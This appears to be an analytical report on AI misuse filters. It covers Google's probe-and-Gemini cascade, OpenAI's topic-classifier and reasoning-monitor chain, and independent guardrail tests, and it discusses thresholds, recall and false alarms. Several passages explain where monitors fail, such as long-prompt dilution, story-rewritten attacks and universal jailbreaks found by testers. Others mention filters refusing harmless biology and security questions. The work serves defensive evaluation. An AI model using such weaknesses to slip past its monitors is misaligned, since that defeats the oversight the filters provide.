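The ordinary traffic consisted of chat and coding requests, with personal data removed, and material from Gemini's training. A second group held harmless security questions that look like attacks, such as requests to explain how a famous breach happened or to check code for vulnerabilities. Security experts selected and labelled the short questions in this group and a collection of short attack requests. Two further collections contained altered attack requests. The researchers applied known jailbreaks to one, and a language model rewrote each request in the other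 as a story.

The remaining collections tested longer inputs. Synthetic conversations of many turns began innocently, and some later became malicious. The very long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. The researchers made them by surrounding an ordinary coding request or an attack request with whole repositories of code.

The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. According to the paper's data overview, they chose thresholds on even less varied data, using only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. They deliberately left coding requests out of these ordinary prompts and used only coding requests as the ordinary prompts in the final test, because a threshold looks more reliable than it is when tested on the same kind of traffic used to choose it.

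### The weighted error

With the miss rate defined as one minus recall, the score that Kramár and colleagues minimise is

weighted error = (50 × false positive rate on ordinary traffic + 5 × miss rate + 2 × false positive rate on harmless security questions) / 57

If several collections belong to the same term, averaging their rates first reproduces the published scores. The researchers wanted almost no false positives on ordinary traffic but could accept an occasional one on a security question.

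With only short ordinary prompts and short attacks available for choosing the threshold, the third term drops out and the divisor becomes 55. Suppose one threshold gives 0.3% false positives and misses 10% of attacks, while a lower one gives 0.7% and 8%:

(50 × 0.3% + 5 × 10%) / 55 = 1.18%

(50 × 0.7% + 5 × 8%) / 55 = 1.36%

The first threshold is better. With equal weights, which is equivalent to using Youden's J, the scores would be 5.15% and 4.35%, and the second would be better. Moving to the lower threshold adds 0.4 percentage points to the false positive rate and removes 2 points from the miss rate, so the second threshold is better when the weight on false positives is less than five times the weight on misses.

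A weight of 50 against 5 seems to treat a false alarm as ten times worse than a missed attack. It does the opposite because, as with Youden's J, the weights apply to rates. In the running example, the lower threshold catches two more attacks and raises about 4,000 more false alarms, or 2,000 per extra catch. The largest number of false alarms that the rule will accept for one extra catch is

(weight on misses / weight on false positives) × (1 − π) / π

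where π is again the base rate. At a base rate of 0.01%, Google's weights accept up to about 1,000 false alarms per catch. If one exchange in 1,000 were harmful, the same weights would accept only about 100. Anyone who sets weights on rates is therefore also making an assumption about how common attacks are, and should state it.

The rule also doesn't limit the number of flags. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, seven times Anthropic's limit, though on different traffic. At the running example's base rate, it would raise about 7,000 false alarms while catching 91 attacks, a precision of 1.3%. That is too low for blocking but might be enough for escalation. The researchers also tried a fixed limit on false positives, but dropped it because a tiny change in a detector's error rate could move the detector from acceptable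 to unacceptable.

### One threshold, two lengths

An attention probe, one of the simpler designs in the study, came very close to the better setting in the worked example. On short prompts, it flagged 0.3% of ordinary traffic and missed 10% of attacks, for a two-term score of 1.18%. The probe the researchers eventually chose scored 1.42% on the same two collections. But the attention probe missed 88% of attacks on very long prompts.

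| Collection | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attention probe | Maximum probe | Chosen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False positives* | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, very long | 0.7% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 1.2% |
| Security questions, short | 14.1% | 10.1% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Security questions, many turns | 19.7% | 3.3% | 9.8% | 11.5% |
| *Misses* | | | | |
| Attacks, short | 8.6% | 10.0% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
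| Attacks, very long | 6.1% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Attacks, many turns | 13.5% | 35.9% | 20.9% | 26.3% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 43.4% | 38.5% | 42.5% |
| **Weighted error** | **2.04%** | **3.53%** | **38.14%** | **2.64%** |

The attention probe fails because it computes a score and a weight for each token, then takes the weighted average of the scores. Suppose an attack contains 200 telling tokens that score +5, and each weighs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary token, which scores −2. With 300 ordinary tokens, the average is almost +5. With 900,000, the telling tokens account for only 18% of the total weight, and the average drops to −0.7, which is below a threshold of zero. A probe that took a plain average did even worse, missing 99% of very long attacks, compared with 14% of short ones.

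The maximum probe avoids dilution by taking only the highest score that each of its 20 scorers gives to any single token, then adding those scores up. It missed none of the very long attacks, but it flagged 82% of very long ordinary prompts because every extra token is another chance to get a high score by chance. If each stretch of 10,000 tokens had an independent 1.12% chance of causing a false alarm, which is this probe's rate on short prompts, about 64% of 900,000-token prompts would cause one.

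The chosen probe is a compromise between the two. It takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest of these averages. Text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage's score, and the averaging limits the influence of one odd token, as it does in Anthropic's probe. The researchers trained it without very long prompts, yet it missed only 3% of very long attacks. Its false positive rate still rose from 0.7% on short ordinary prompts to 1.2% on very long ones.

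Training on very long prompts also works. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of very long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much because the stored activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. Google also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, its system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the best versions. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and the two that the researchers kept also relied on maxima. The later one had a weighted error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the chosen probe's.

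A simpler fix might have been a separate threshold for long prompts. The attention probe flagged none of the 812 very long ordinary prompts, so its threshold for prompts of that length could have been lowered. This would help only if very long attacks still scored higher than very long ordinary prompts, which error rates at one threshold can't show. To check, an operator would need to plot a separate ROC curve for each length. A new threshold is enough if the curve for long prompts is still good; otherwise, the probe itself needs to change.

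Prompted language models are also worse at detecting long attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest model in the comparison, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of very long ones.

### Changing the weights

The maximum probe's false alarms on very long prompts have a weight of 50 and raise its weighted error to 38%. The attention probe's misses have a weight of 5, which is spread over five attack collections, so an 88% miss rate in one of them adds only 1.5 points. If the attention probe had missed as few very long attacks as Flash did, its weighted error would have been about 2.1%, level with Flash's.

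In an earlier version of the rule, Kramár and colleagues gave misses a weight of 1. They found that this led to extremely high miss rates, so they raised the weight to 5. They published the results for both versions.

| Detector | Weighted error with misses at 5 | Rank of 16 | Weighted error with misses at 1 | Rank of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1 | 1.32% | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 2 | 0.94% | 3 (tied) |
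| Chosen probe | 2.64% | 6 | 0.88% | 2 |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 9 | 0.94% | 3 (tied) |

With misses weighted at 1, the attention probe tied for third place despite missing 92% of very long attacks. Ranks can be compared between the two columns, but errors can't be compared directly because their scale changes with the weights. The paper's statement that one probe outperforms all the language models doesn't match its main results, in which Flash and Pro come first and second. The statement may be left over from the earlier weights, which favoured probes.

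Part of the reshuffling occurs because new weights can move only the probes' thresholds. Flash made the same errors under both weightings, but the chosen probe's false positive rate on short ordinary prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, while its misses on short attacks rose from 9% to 17%. In the running example, this change avoids about 4,900 false alarms but misses eight more attacks, or roughly 600 false alarms avoided per additional missed attack. At that base rate, catching one more attack justifies up to 1,000 false alarms under a weight of 5 but only up to 200 under a weight of 1, so the better threshold differs between the two weightings.

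The data can't settle how many interrupted users one stopped attack is worth. In this study the researchers decided this themselves and revised their answer after seeing the results. That is reasonable in research, and they disclosed it, but it would be a weak procedure for a deployed filter, because whoever sets the weights after seeing the results can also choose the winner. It would be better for engineers to report which combinations of error rates are achievable, and for someone responsible for both the security risk and the service to users to decide beforehand how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack.

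False alarms on security questions often affect defenders. Flash flagged 14% of the short harmless security questions, about 50 times its rate on ordinary traffic. Whether a weight of 2 on these errors is too low depends on how common such questions are. If there is one for every 25 ordinary prompts, weights of 2 for security questions and 50 for ordinary prompts count each false alarm equally. With one for every 100, a false alarm on a security question counts four times as much as one on an ordinary prompt, and with one for every ten, it counts less than half as much. The weight had no influence on the thresholds if, as the paper's overview indicates, the data for choosing them contained no security questions.

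Companies currently make these judgments themselves. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body that includes Google, describes how member firms decide which safeguards are sufficient. Many cyber skills serve both attack and defence, so the Forum expects firms to weigh the benefits to defenders too, but this does not settle how much those benefits should count. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the safety policy that Google's AI laboratory published in April 2026, criticises the policy for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Publishing the weights, as Kramár and colleagues did for their experiments, at least lets outsiders recalculate the results with their own.

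The weights also need not be the same for every harm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers a later model, evaluates safeguards against cyber misuse separately from those against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Ordinary users ask far fewer questions that resemble weapons research than questions that resemble hacking, so a filter for weapons can probably weight misses more heavily without flagging too many harmless questions.

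### Asking a language model about the middle

Flash and the chosen probe make different mistakes. Flash is better on ordinary traffic, many-turn attacks and attacks rewritten as stories, while the probe raises fewer false alarms on security questions and misses fewer very long attacks. The probe also costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined them in a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score:

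- at or below the lower threshold, the exchange is clear
- at or above the upper threshold, the filter flags it
- in between, Flash decides.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie et al. had already proposed using a probe as a first filter. They had found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models with roughly a millionth of the computation. Anthropic had found that simple probes performed comparably to a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. Unlike the probe in Anthropic's production filter, Google's can also flag an exchange without a second model checking it.

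Suppose that, in the running example, the lower threshold clears 96% of harmless exchanges and 5 of the 100 harmful ones, while the upper threshold flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges and 70 harmful ones. Flash then receives the remaining 3.9% of harmless exchanges and 25 harmful ones. If it flags 1% of those harmless exchanges and 90% of the harmful ones, the cascade catches 92 or 93 harmful exchanges and raises about 1,390 false alarms. Flash can't correct the roughly 1,000 false alarms from the upper threshold or catch the five harmful exchanges cleared by the lower one, because it doesn't receive them. Moving the thresholds apart reduces both problems but sends more exchanges to Flash.

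The simplest way to set the two thresholds is to start from the probe's ordinary threshold and defer to Flash every case that scores within a fixed distance on either side. At a distance of zero the probe decides every case, and as the distance grows, more cases go to Flash until it decides them all. But the probe may be more reliable at one end of its range than at the other, so the best band may not be symmetrical. Kramár and colleagues therefore let both thresholds vary freely. Each pair of thresholds gives one point on a graph of cost against weighted error, and the points that no other pair beats on both measures form the cost-accuracy frontier.

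With a finite sample, the frontier is a set of separate points. An operator can fill the gaps by randomly splitting traffic between two pairs. Suppose one pair defers 2% of exchanges and has a weighted error of 2.4%, while another defers 6% and has an error of 2.0%. Using each for a random half of the traffic gives, on average, 4% deferral and an error of 2.2%. Other proportions give the other points on the straight line between the two pairs. If the best single pair at 4% deferral has an error of 2.3%, the operator can discard it because the mixture has a lower error.

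Trying every pair of thresholds would be slow, since a sample of 10,000 exchanges has about 50 million pairs. The researchers use a shortcut, whose core idea came from Gemini 3.0 Pro DeepThink and other language models. It starts with every exchange deferred to Flash, then returns exchanges to the probe a few at a time, either clearing those with the lowest scores or flagging those with the highest. At each step it chooses the option that adds less error per call to Flash avoided. Moving one threshold doesn't affect the other until they meet, so this greedy procedure finds the whole frontier. Sorting the scores takes most of the computing time.

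An operator who wants the lowest possible error doesn't need to randomise, because the error of a mixture always lies between the errors of its two parts. Randomising is useful only for meeting a fixed computing budget that falls between the amounts two pairs need. It also weakens security, because a user who repeats a request may get a different decision the second time.

### A large saving and an uncertain gain

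Deferring about 8% of exchanges to Flash gave the cascade its lowest weighted error, which was below that of either the probe or Flash alone. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the comparison left out the cost of the text Pro generates while reasoning.

Kramár and colleagues say that beating Flash costs roughly one fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. This seems inconsistent with 8% deferral, which should cost about one twelfth as much if the deferred prompts are of average length. An appendix to the paper gives 3% for the same setting, which would cost about one thirty-third as much. The one-fiftieth figure may refer to a different point on the frontier, since matching Flash requires fewer calls than reaching the lowest error. Or the deferred prompts may be shorter than average, which would make a large difference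 in a test that includes prompts of 900,000 tokens. In each case, the saving is more than 90%.

The deferral rate in production would probably be different. The test data include more than 17,000 attacks altered by known jailbreaks and about 33,000 short ordinary prompts, but attacks are rare in real traffic. Flash would receive a much smaller share of prompts if ordinary prompts mostly score well below the lower threshold, and a larger share if real users send many security questions.

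The gain in accuracy is much less certain than the saving. The error bars are wide, and those for most settings overlap. They also measure different things for different detectors. The researchers trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on the data for choosing thresholds. A probe's error bar shows how much its result might change with another 100 attempts, but not how much it might change with different test prompts. Flash's error bar covers only the variation from the choice of test prompts, and the cascade's covers both sources of variation.

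Flash's published score of 2.04% has a 95% range of roughly 1.7% to 2.4%, based on the paper's error-bar formula. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 812 very long ordinary prompts, which carry 44% of the weight in the final score. Flash raised six false positives on them and the chosen probe raised ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The weight of 50 makes false positives on ordinary traffic the most important errors in the comparison, so the collections that measure them need to be the largest.

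The researchers also drew the frontier from results on the test data, so its lowest point looks somewhat better than it would on new prompts. They don't consider this a problem because they varied only one quantity along the curve. The bias is probably small, but the cascade's advantage over Flash is small too. An operator could rely on the cascade to cut costs sharply with little or no loss of accuracy, but would need a larger test to know whether it catches more attacks than Flash alone at the same false positive rate.

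## OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's first detector checks only whether a message concerns a sensitive subject, such as biology, whereas the first detectors in Anthropic's and Google's cascades check for harm. OpenAI's second detector, a language model that reasons through the company's rules, then determines whether the content breaks them.

### How the two tiers developed

OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025. They ran with a monitor that detected prompts about chemical and biological threats, according to CADE's news report *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. That July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could use a web browser and a computer terminal, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level that requires safeguards under its safety policy. OpenAI also extended this approach to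 cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in that field.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes the arrangement for three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. The first tier scans messages in every conversation with small, fast classifiers that detect the two sensitive subjects. If any of them fires, the content goes to the second tier, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released for checking text against a written policy. This model assigns the response to a category in OpenAI's list of threats, and the system blocks the response if that category counts as high-risk. The topic classifiers therefore follow the "any fires" rule, but a block requires both tiers to fire.

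OpenAI does not describe a numerical threshold for the second tier. The tier's strictness depends on which categories the system blocks, which vary by user. Vetted biologists and security researchers can get some help that the system blocks for everyone else, but it still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous categories.

The July release also added activation classifiers, OpenAI's counterpart to probes. In Sol and Terra, some work as extra topic classifiers in the first tier. In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers also run while the model writes. If one fires, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, and then either resumes the response or ends it. A false alarm that the check corrects briefly delays the response.

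OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes the same two tiers and pause. For users flagged as high risk, Astra refuses a wider range of requests and the monitors read more context. OpenAI also added a monitor for cases where the model itself exceeds its instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, still had biological classifiers outside the model, since the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, compares variants with and without them.

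### What the published recall covers

OpenAI published the recall of the whole chain for GPT-5.6, but no separate figures for the two tiers and no precision or false positive rate.

| Subject | Recall on prompts | Recall on responses | Overall recall | Overall recall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

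The last column is calculated from the others. OpenAI doesn't define "overall", but the overall figure is higher than both the prompt and response figures, so it can't be their average. Most likely an exchange counts as caught if the chain flags either the prompt or the response. If so, and if all three figures come from the same exchanges, independent errors would leave 12.3% × 10.3% = 1.3% of the biology exchanges unflagged. The actual share is 5.2%, four times as high. The ratio is about the same in cybersecurity, where scanning prompts as well as responses adds less than one percentage point of recall. The correlation ρ between the two sets of misses is about 0.4 in biology and 0.8 in cybersecurity.

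The test set mixes borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators had found, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in use. Subject experts checked the examples. OpenAI deliberately made the set difficult, which lowers recall below what the chain would achieve on typical harmful exchanges. But if investigators found their conversations because an earlier version of the same classifiers had flagged them, the set contains too few of the exchanges that such classifiers miss, and the measured recall is too high. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect is larger. OpenAI also has not published the set's size. If it included 500 biology examples, chance alone would make the 94.8% uncertain by about two points either way.

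On prompts that red-teamers wrote while attempting six newer tasks, which stand in for more advanced biological threats, the safeguards had an early recall of 93.5%. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, using its own collection of biology requests. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. That figure includes refusals by the model itself, so one might expect it to be higher than the monitors' recall. It may be lower because SecureBio's idea of what to refuse is broader than OpenAI's.

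OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. Broader rules, more false alarms and more cyber traffic are likelier explanations for the increase than a tenfold rise in recall, which would be possible only if the earlier recall had been at most 10%. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards inconvenience harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

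### The recall bound of a chain

As in any cascade, the chain's recall is t × m, where t is the share of harmful exchanges that the first tier passes on and m is the share of those that the second tier flags. Neither share can be lower than the chain's recall. In biology, overall recall was 94.8%, so the first tier passed on at least 94.8% of the harmful exchanges in the test set, and the second tier flagged at least 94.8% of the harmful ones it received. In cybersecurity, the minimum for each tier is 80.6%.

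The published figures don't show which tier causes the misses, such as the 19.4% of cybersecurity test exchanges that went unflagged. If the first tier didn't pass them on, OpenAI should lower that tier's thresholds or add a topic classifier. If the reasoning model received and cleared them, it needs a clearer policy or better training, and sending it more traffic wouldn't help. OpenAI can find out by checking which of the missed exchanges reached the second tier.

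Testing each tier alone and multiplying the recalls can give the wrong figure for the chain, because m applies only to what the first tier passes on, while a test of the second tier alone includes exchanges that it would never receive in use. If a and b are the two recalls measured alone on the same exchanges, the chain's recall can lie anywhere from a + b − 1 to the smaller of a and b. For example, if both were 85% in cybersecurity, multiplying would give 72%, but the chain's recall could be anywhere from 70% to 85%, a range that includes OpenAI's published 80.6%.

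A chain, like any "all fire" rule, catches more harmful exchanges when its tiers miss the same ones, but tiers that look for different things may share fewer misses. If the topic classifiers miss exchanges whose subject is unclear, while the reasoning model misses exchanges whose subject is obvious but whose harm is borderline, the losses add up and the chain catches about 70% of harmful exchanges.

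Multiplication is even riskier when the figures come from different test sets. Without its monitors, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of OpenAI's severe biology prompts. Multiplying its failure rate by the monitors' miss rate, 5.7% × 5.2%, gives an estimate that 0.3% of such requests would succeed. If the monitors missed mostly the same requests that the model failed to refuse, the true figure could be around 5%. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to reduce this overlap, but has not published a measurement of it.

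The model's refusal rate can also change between versions. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the outside classifiers disabled, rarely refused requests in one of SecureBio's biological misuse tests. Every variant with production safeguards refused them. A test of the complete system would not have revealed that one of its layers, the model's own refusals, had almost stopped working for that task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test without the outside classifiers.

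### Detecting a topic instead of harm

Suppose that 20,000 of the running example's 1,000,000 exchanges concern biology, including all 100 harmful ones. A perfect topic classifier sends all 20,000 to the reasoning model. Students' homework and hospital paperwork are correct detections because they are about biology, so improving the classifier can't bring the volume below 20,000. A first stage that detects harm, like Anthropic's, has no such minimum, because a better detector can pass on fewer harmless exchanges without losing recall. The volume from a topic filter also depends on what people ask about, so an outbreak in the news would raise the reasoning model's workload even if misuse didn't change.

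In return, the first tier has an easier task. It is usually clear from the text whether a message concerns virology, but the danger may depend on small details or on the user's purpose. A harm detector can miss a dangerous request that looks like legitimate research. A topic classifier still passes that request on to a more capable model, which judges whether it is dangerous. The topic classifier is more likely to miss an exchange whose subject is hard to recognise, such as a general engineering question that matters only because of something said much earlier.

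OpenAI can also change which biology content it permits by updating only the second tier, because the topic that the first tier detects stays the same. If the first tier detected harm instead, it might need retraining after such a change. However, a topic filter offers no protection in fields without a topic classifier.

A topic filter is also easier to check. If it recognises 98% of biology exchanges, it misses 400 of the 20,000, and a random sample of 50,000 unflagged exchanges would contain about 20 of those misses but at most a few harmful exchanges. However, recall on biology in general can differ from t, because the filter could recognise nearly all homework questions and still miss a larger share of the harmful exchanges, if those more often have an unclear subject.

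The first tier only escalates exchanges to the reasoning model, so nearly all wrongly blocked responses come from the reasoning model. Among the exchanges it receives, one in 200 is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 in all traffic. If it flags 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges and 1% of the harmless ones, it raises 199 false alarms, for a precision of 32%. If it flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones, it raises 20, for a precision of 83%. The false-positive rate has to be measured on harmless biology exchanges, because ordinary conversation rarely reaches this model and including it would make the rate look too low.

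All those false alarms affect people who work on or study biology. In SecureBio's test, GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on allowed 95.3% of harmless biology requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A 4.7% refusal rate would block more than 900 of the example's harmless biology exchanges. The filters may cause fewer false alarms than that, because the rate also includes refusals by the model itself and real requests may be easier to classify than test prompts.

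### Reviewing accounts as well as exchanges

OpenAI is less concerned about one response getting past one layer, because it expects someone building a biological weapon to need repeated help with many steps, and a serious cyberattack to take dozens to hundreds of turns. Accounts that cross a risk threshold go to deeper automated review, and some go to human reviewers. OpenAI can then monitor an account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to sensitive capabilities, or ban it. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier for the user to each request, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

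To see how this changes the cost of a miss, suppose a ban follows after k flags and the filter has recall r on each harmful exchange. The number of harmful exchanges that get through before the ban is, on average,

k × (1 − r) / r

If users are banned after five flags, a user would get on average 0.3 harmful answers before the ban at the biology recall of 94.8%, and 1.2 at the cybersecurity recall of 80.6%. One or two answers are of limited use if the harmful project needs 50. Without bans, about ten of 50 cybersecurity requests would get through, and the user could keep trying the rest.

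A lower k stops misuse sooner but catches more innocent people. With a 1% false positive rate, a biologist with 500 harmless exchanges would collect five flags on average and be more likely than not to reach the limit, while someone with 20 such exchanges almost never would. A plain count of flags therefore penalises heavy legitimate use, so reviewers also need to consider severity and context. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for this reason, and directs some affected users to its programmes for vetted researchers.

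Providers can use the same information with fewer drawbacks by treating accounts more strictly without banning them. Detector A from the running example has a precision of 7.4% on all traffic. If one exchange in ten is harmful among accounts that already have several flags, its precision on those accounts is 99%. A lower threshold for them is then reasonable, and Astra's more conservative setting for high-risk users follows the same principle.

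The formula assumes that the filter catches each exchange independently and with the same probability. If the 19.4% of cyber exchanges that the filter missed all came from a fifth of harmful users, and it missed every exchange from them, those users would never be flagged. Account review based on flags would then not catch them. A universal jailbreak can produce this pattern, so the protection that bans provide depends heavily on how hard such jailbreaks are to find.

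The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours, and some worked across long tasks. Its testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, which real attackers can't. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it received, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria. It also reports that its own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, which it then took steps to block.

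## Independent tests of filter configurations

Outside researchers have no access to the companies' filters or traffic, so they build their own filters from detectors that anyone can buy or download and test them on public prompts. These tests reveal less about production traffic, but the researchers can change one setting at a time and publish every count.

### An input gate and a tiered gate

Jev is one of the decision models that return probabilities instead of text. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, used it to protect Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model that answers most harmful requests. They compared three configurations:

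- the model alone
- an input gate, which blocks a prompt if Jev's score is 0.50 or higher
- a tiered gate, which blocks prompts at 0.90 or higher and passes those below 0.30. For scores in between, the model writes a response, and Jev blocks that response if it scores 0.50 or higher.

The harmful prompts were 520 blunt requests from the AdvBench collection and 200 from XSTest, a test of needless refusals. XSTest also supplied 250 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous. Cognetti and Krishnamachari stored one response per prompt and all of Jev's scores, then replayed this data to work out what each configuration would have done.

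| Configuration | AdvBench answered, of 520 | XSTest harmful answered, of 200 | All harmful answered, of 720 | XSTest harmless refused, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 349 | 178 | 527 (73.2%) | 3 (1.2%) |
| Input gate | 2 | 15 | 17 (2.4%) | 27 (10.8%) |
| Tiered gate | 3 | 37 | 40 (5.6%) | 10 (4.0%) |

The tiered gate refuses fewer harmless prompts but lets more harmful ones through, so the table alone can't show which design is better. At a threshold of 0.765, the simple input gate refuses 10 harmless prompts, the same number as the tiered gate, and the model answers 33 harmful ones, compared with 40 under the tiered gate. Retuning all three of the tiered gate's thresholds reduces the number of harmful prompts answered from 40 to 28.

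That leaves the tiered gate ahead by five prompts out of 720, but the thresholds were chosen on the same prompts used to measure the result. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned both designs on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the advantage disappeared. Both answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14% of harmless ones, and the best tiered gate used no output review at all. The tuning had capped refusals of harmless prompts at 10%, but the test portion contained only 100 such prompts, so chance alone moves that rate by about three points.

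Output review added little even in the original setting. Jev reviewed 79 responses and blocked 13, seven to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones. It scored each response without the prompt, so it could easily miss context. A question about staging a massacre for a television show passed the input gate with a score of 0.41, but the response scored 0.64 and Jev blocked it.

The failure counts also include every answer to a harmful prompt, even if the answer is harmless. One of the researchers read a random sample of 40 such answers from the unprotected model and found that six were harmless. About 450 of the 527 answers in the first row are therefore probably harmful.

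### What a filter adds to the model's own refusals

At a threshold of 0.50, Jev blocked 698 of the 720 harmful prompts, a recall of 97%. But the model would have refused 188 of those by itself. The filter's contribution is the number of harmful answers it prevents:

contribution = harmful prompts answered without the filter − harmful prompts answered with it

Here that is 527 − 17 = 510. The downside was 24 additional refusals of harmless prompts that the model would otherwise have answered.

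The filter's contribution is large because this model refuses only 27% of harmful prompts. If the model answered just 5% of them, or 36 prompts, the same filter could prevent at most 36 harmful answers but would still block the same 24 harmless prompts. A threshold that suits this model can therefore be too strict for one that refuses more harmful prompts. A filter may contribute far more against jailbreaks than against plain requests, because jailbreaks are designed to defeat the model's refusals, but neither collection was built to include them.

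The model's refusals also affect which threshold looks best. A common measure for choosing one is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × catches / (2 × catches + misses + false alarms)

Jev's F1 for classifying prompts is highest, at 0.971, with a threshold of 0.60. Cognetti and Krishnamachari scored the input gate and model together by averaging the F1 for harmful prompts and the F1 for harmless ones. This average is highest at a threshold of 0.74. The first calculation overstates the harm of raising the threshold because it counts every harmful prompt that Jev lets through as a miss, even though the model refuses some of them. Part of the shift from 0.60 to 0.74 may instead come from the averaging, which gives more weight to the smaller group of harmless prompts.

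Lowering the threshold can only reduce the number of harmful answers, so neither peak marks the fewest. For the whole system, F1 for harmful prompts is 0.970 at thresholds of both 0.50 and 0.765, but the model answers 17 harmful prompts at the first threshold and 33 at the second. The scores are equal because the 16 additional harmful answers are offset by 17 fewer refusals of harmless prompts.

### Why AdvBench looked insensitive to the threshold

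Raising Jev's threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 only slightly reduces the number of AdvBench prompts it blocks, from 517 to 510 out of 520. On XSTest's harmful prompts, the same change reduces the number blocked from 181 to 151 out of 200.

The difference comes from the scores. AdvBench prompts score 0.98 on average, so most lie above any threshold an operator would consider. XSTest's harmful prompts average 0.87, and many lie in the range over which the threshold varies. Its harmless prompts average 0.14, but some score much higher. A question about choking an opponent in judo and one about ways of executing a person both score 0.88, so no threshold on the score can separate them, although only the second is labelled harmful.

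At a threshold of 0.90, recall is 98% on AdvBench but 76% on XSTest. An operator who tested only on AdvBench might conclude from the high recall and few false alarms that this setting is safe. Plotting recall against the threshold separately for each collection would show the difference. Pooling the collections would partly hide it, since AdvBench supplies 72% of the harmful prompts.

### A margin that depends on the threshold

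In a filter with several stages, changing one setting can alter the effect of another. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a three-stage pipeline to test how much of the work ordinary processors could do. The first stage classifies some prompts immediately by matching them against a list of fixed text patterns. The second stage uses LightGBM, a classifier made of many small decision trees, which relies mainly on the frequencies of words and character sequences. If LightGBM's result is inconclusive, the prompt goes to Mamba, a small neural network that runs on a graphics processor.

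LightGBM escalates a prompt when its score is within a fixed margin of the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.50 and a margin of 0.15, it escalates scores from 0.35 to 0.65. For toxic language, however, the researchers' tuning had selected a threshold of 0.15:

| Margin around a threshold of 0.15 | Scores escalated | Mean latency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 58.6 ms |
| 0.15 | 0 to 0.30 | 74.5 ms |

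With the wider margin, LightGBM can't clear any prompt, because even a score of zero falls inside the band. Only 8% of the prompts in this test were toxic, so most scores were low, and the pipeline escalated 99.5% of prompts. The pipeline's latency is consistent with that rate, given that LightGBM takes about 49 milliseconds and Mamba about 24. The same calculation suggests that the narrower margin escalated roughly 40% of prompts.

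With a margin this wide, the cascade no longer saves money. Majhi and colleagues estimate that LightGBM costs $2.77 per million prompts and Mamba $6.80. Under the cost formula for cascades, the pair is cheaper than Mamba alone only if LightGBM escalates less than 59% of prompts. When it escalates 99.5%, the pair costs about $9.50 per million prompts, 40% more than Mamba alone. The researchers recommend a separate margin for each task. Choosing the lower and upper thresholds independently, as in Google's cascade, would also work.

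### Errors that no margin corrects

Widening the margin helps only with prompts on which the first stage is uncertain. Majhi and colleagues also trained LightGBM on four collections of jailbreaks and tested it on five others. The classifier counts words and gives almost no weight to unfamiliar wording, so it gave many attacks confidently low scores. Increasing the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 raised F1 from 0.478 to 0.573, but the pipeline still missed 1,910 of the 3,196 attacks.

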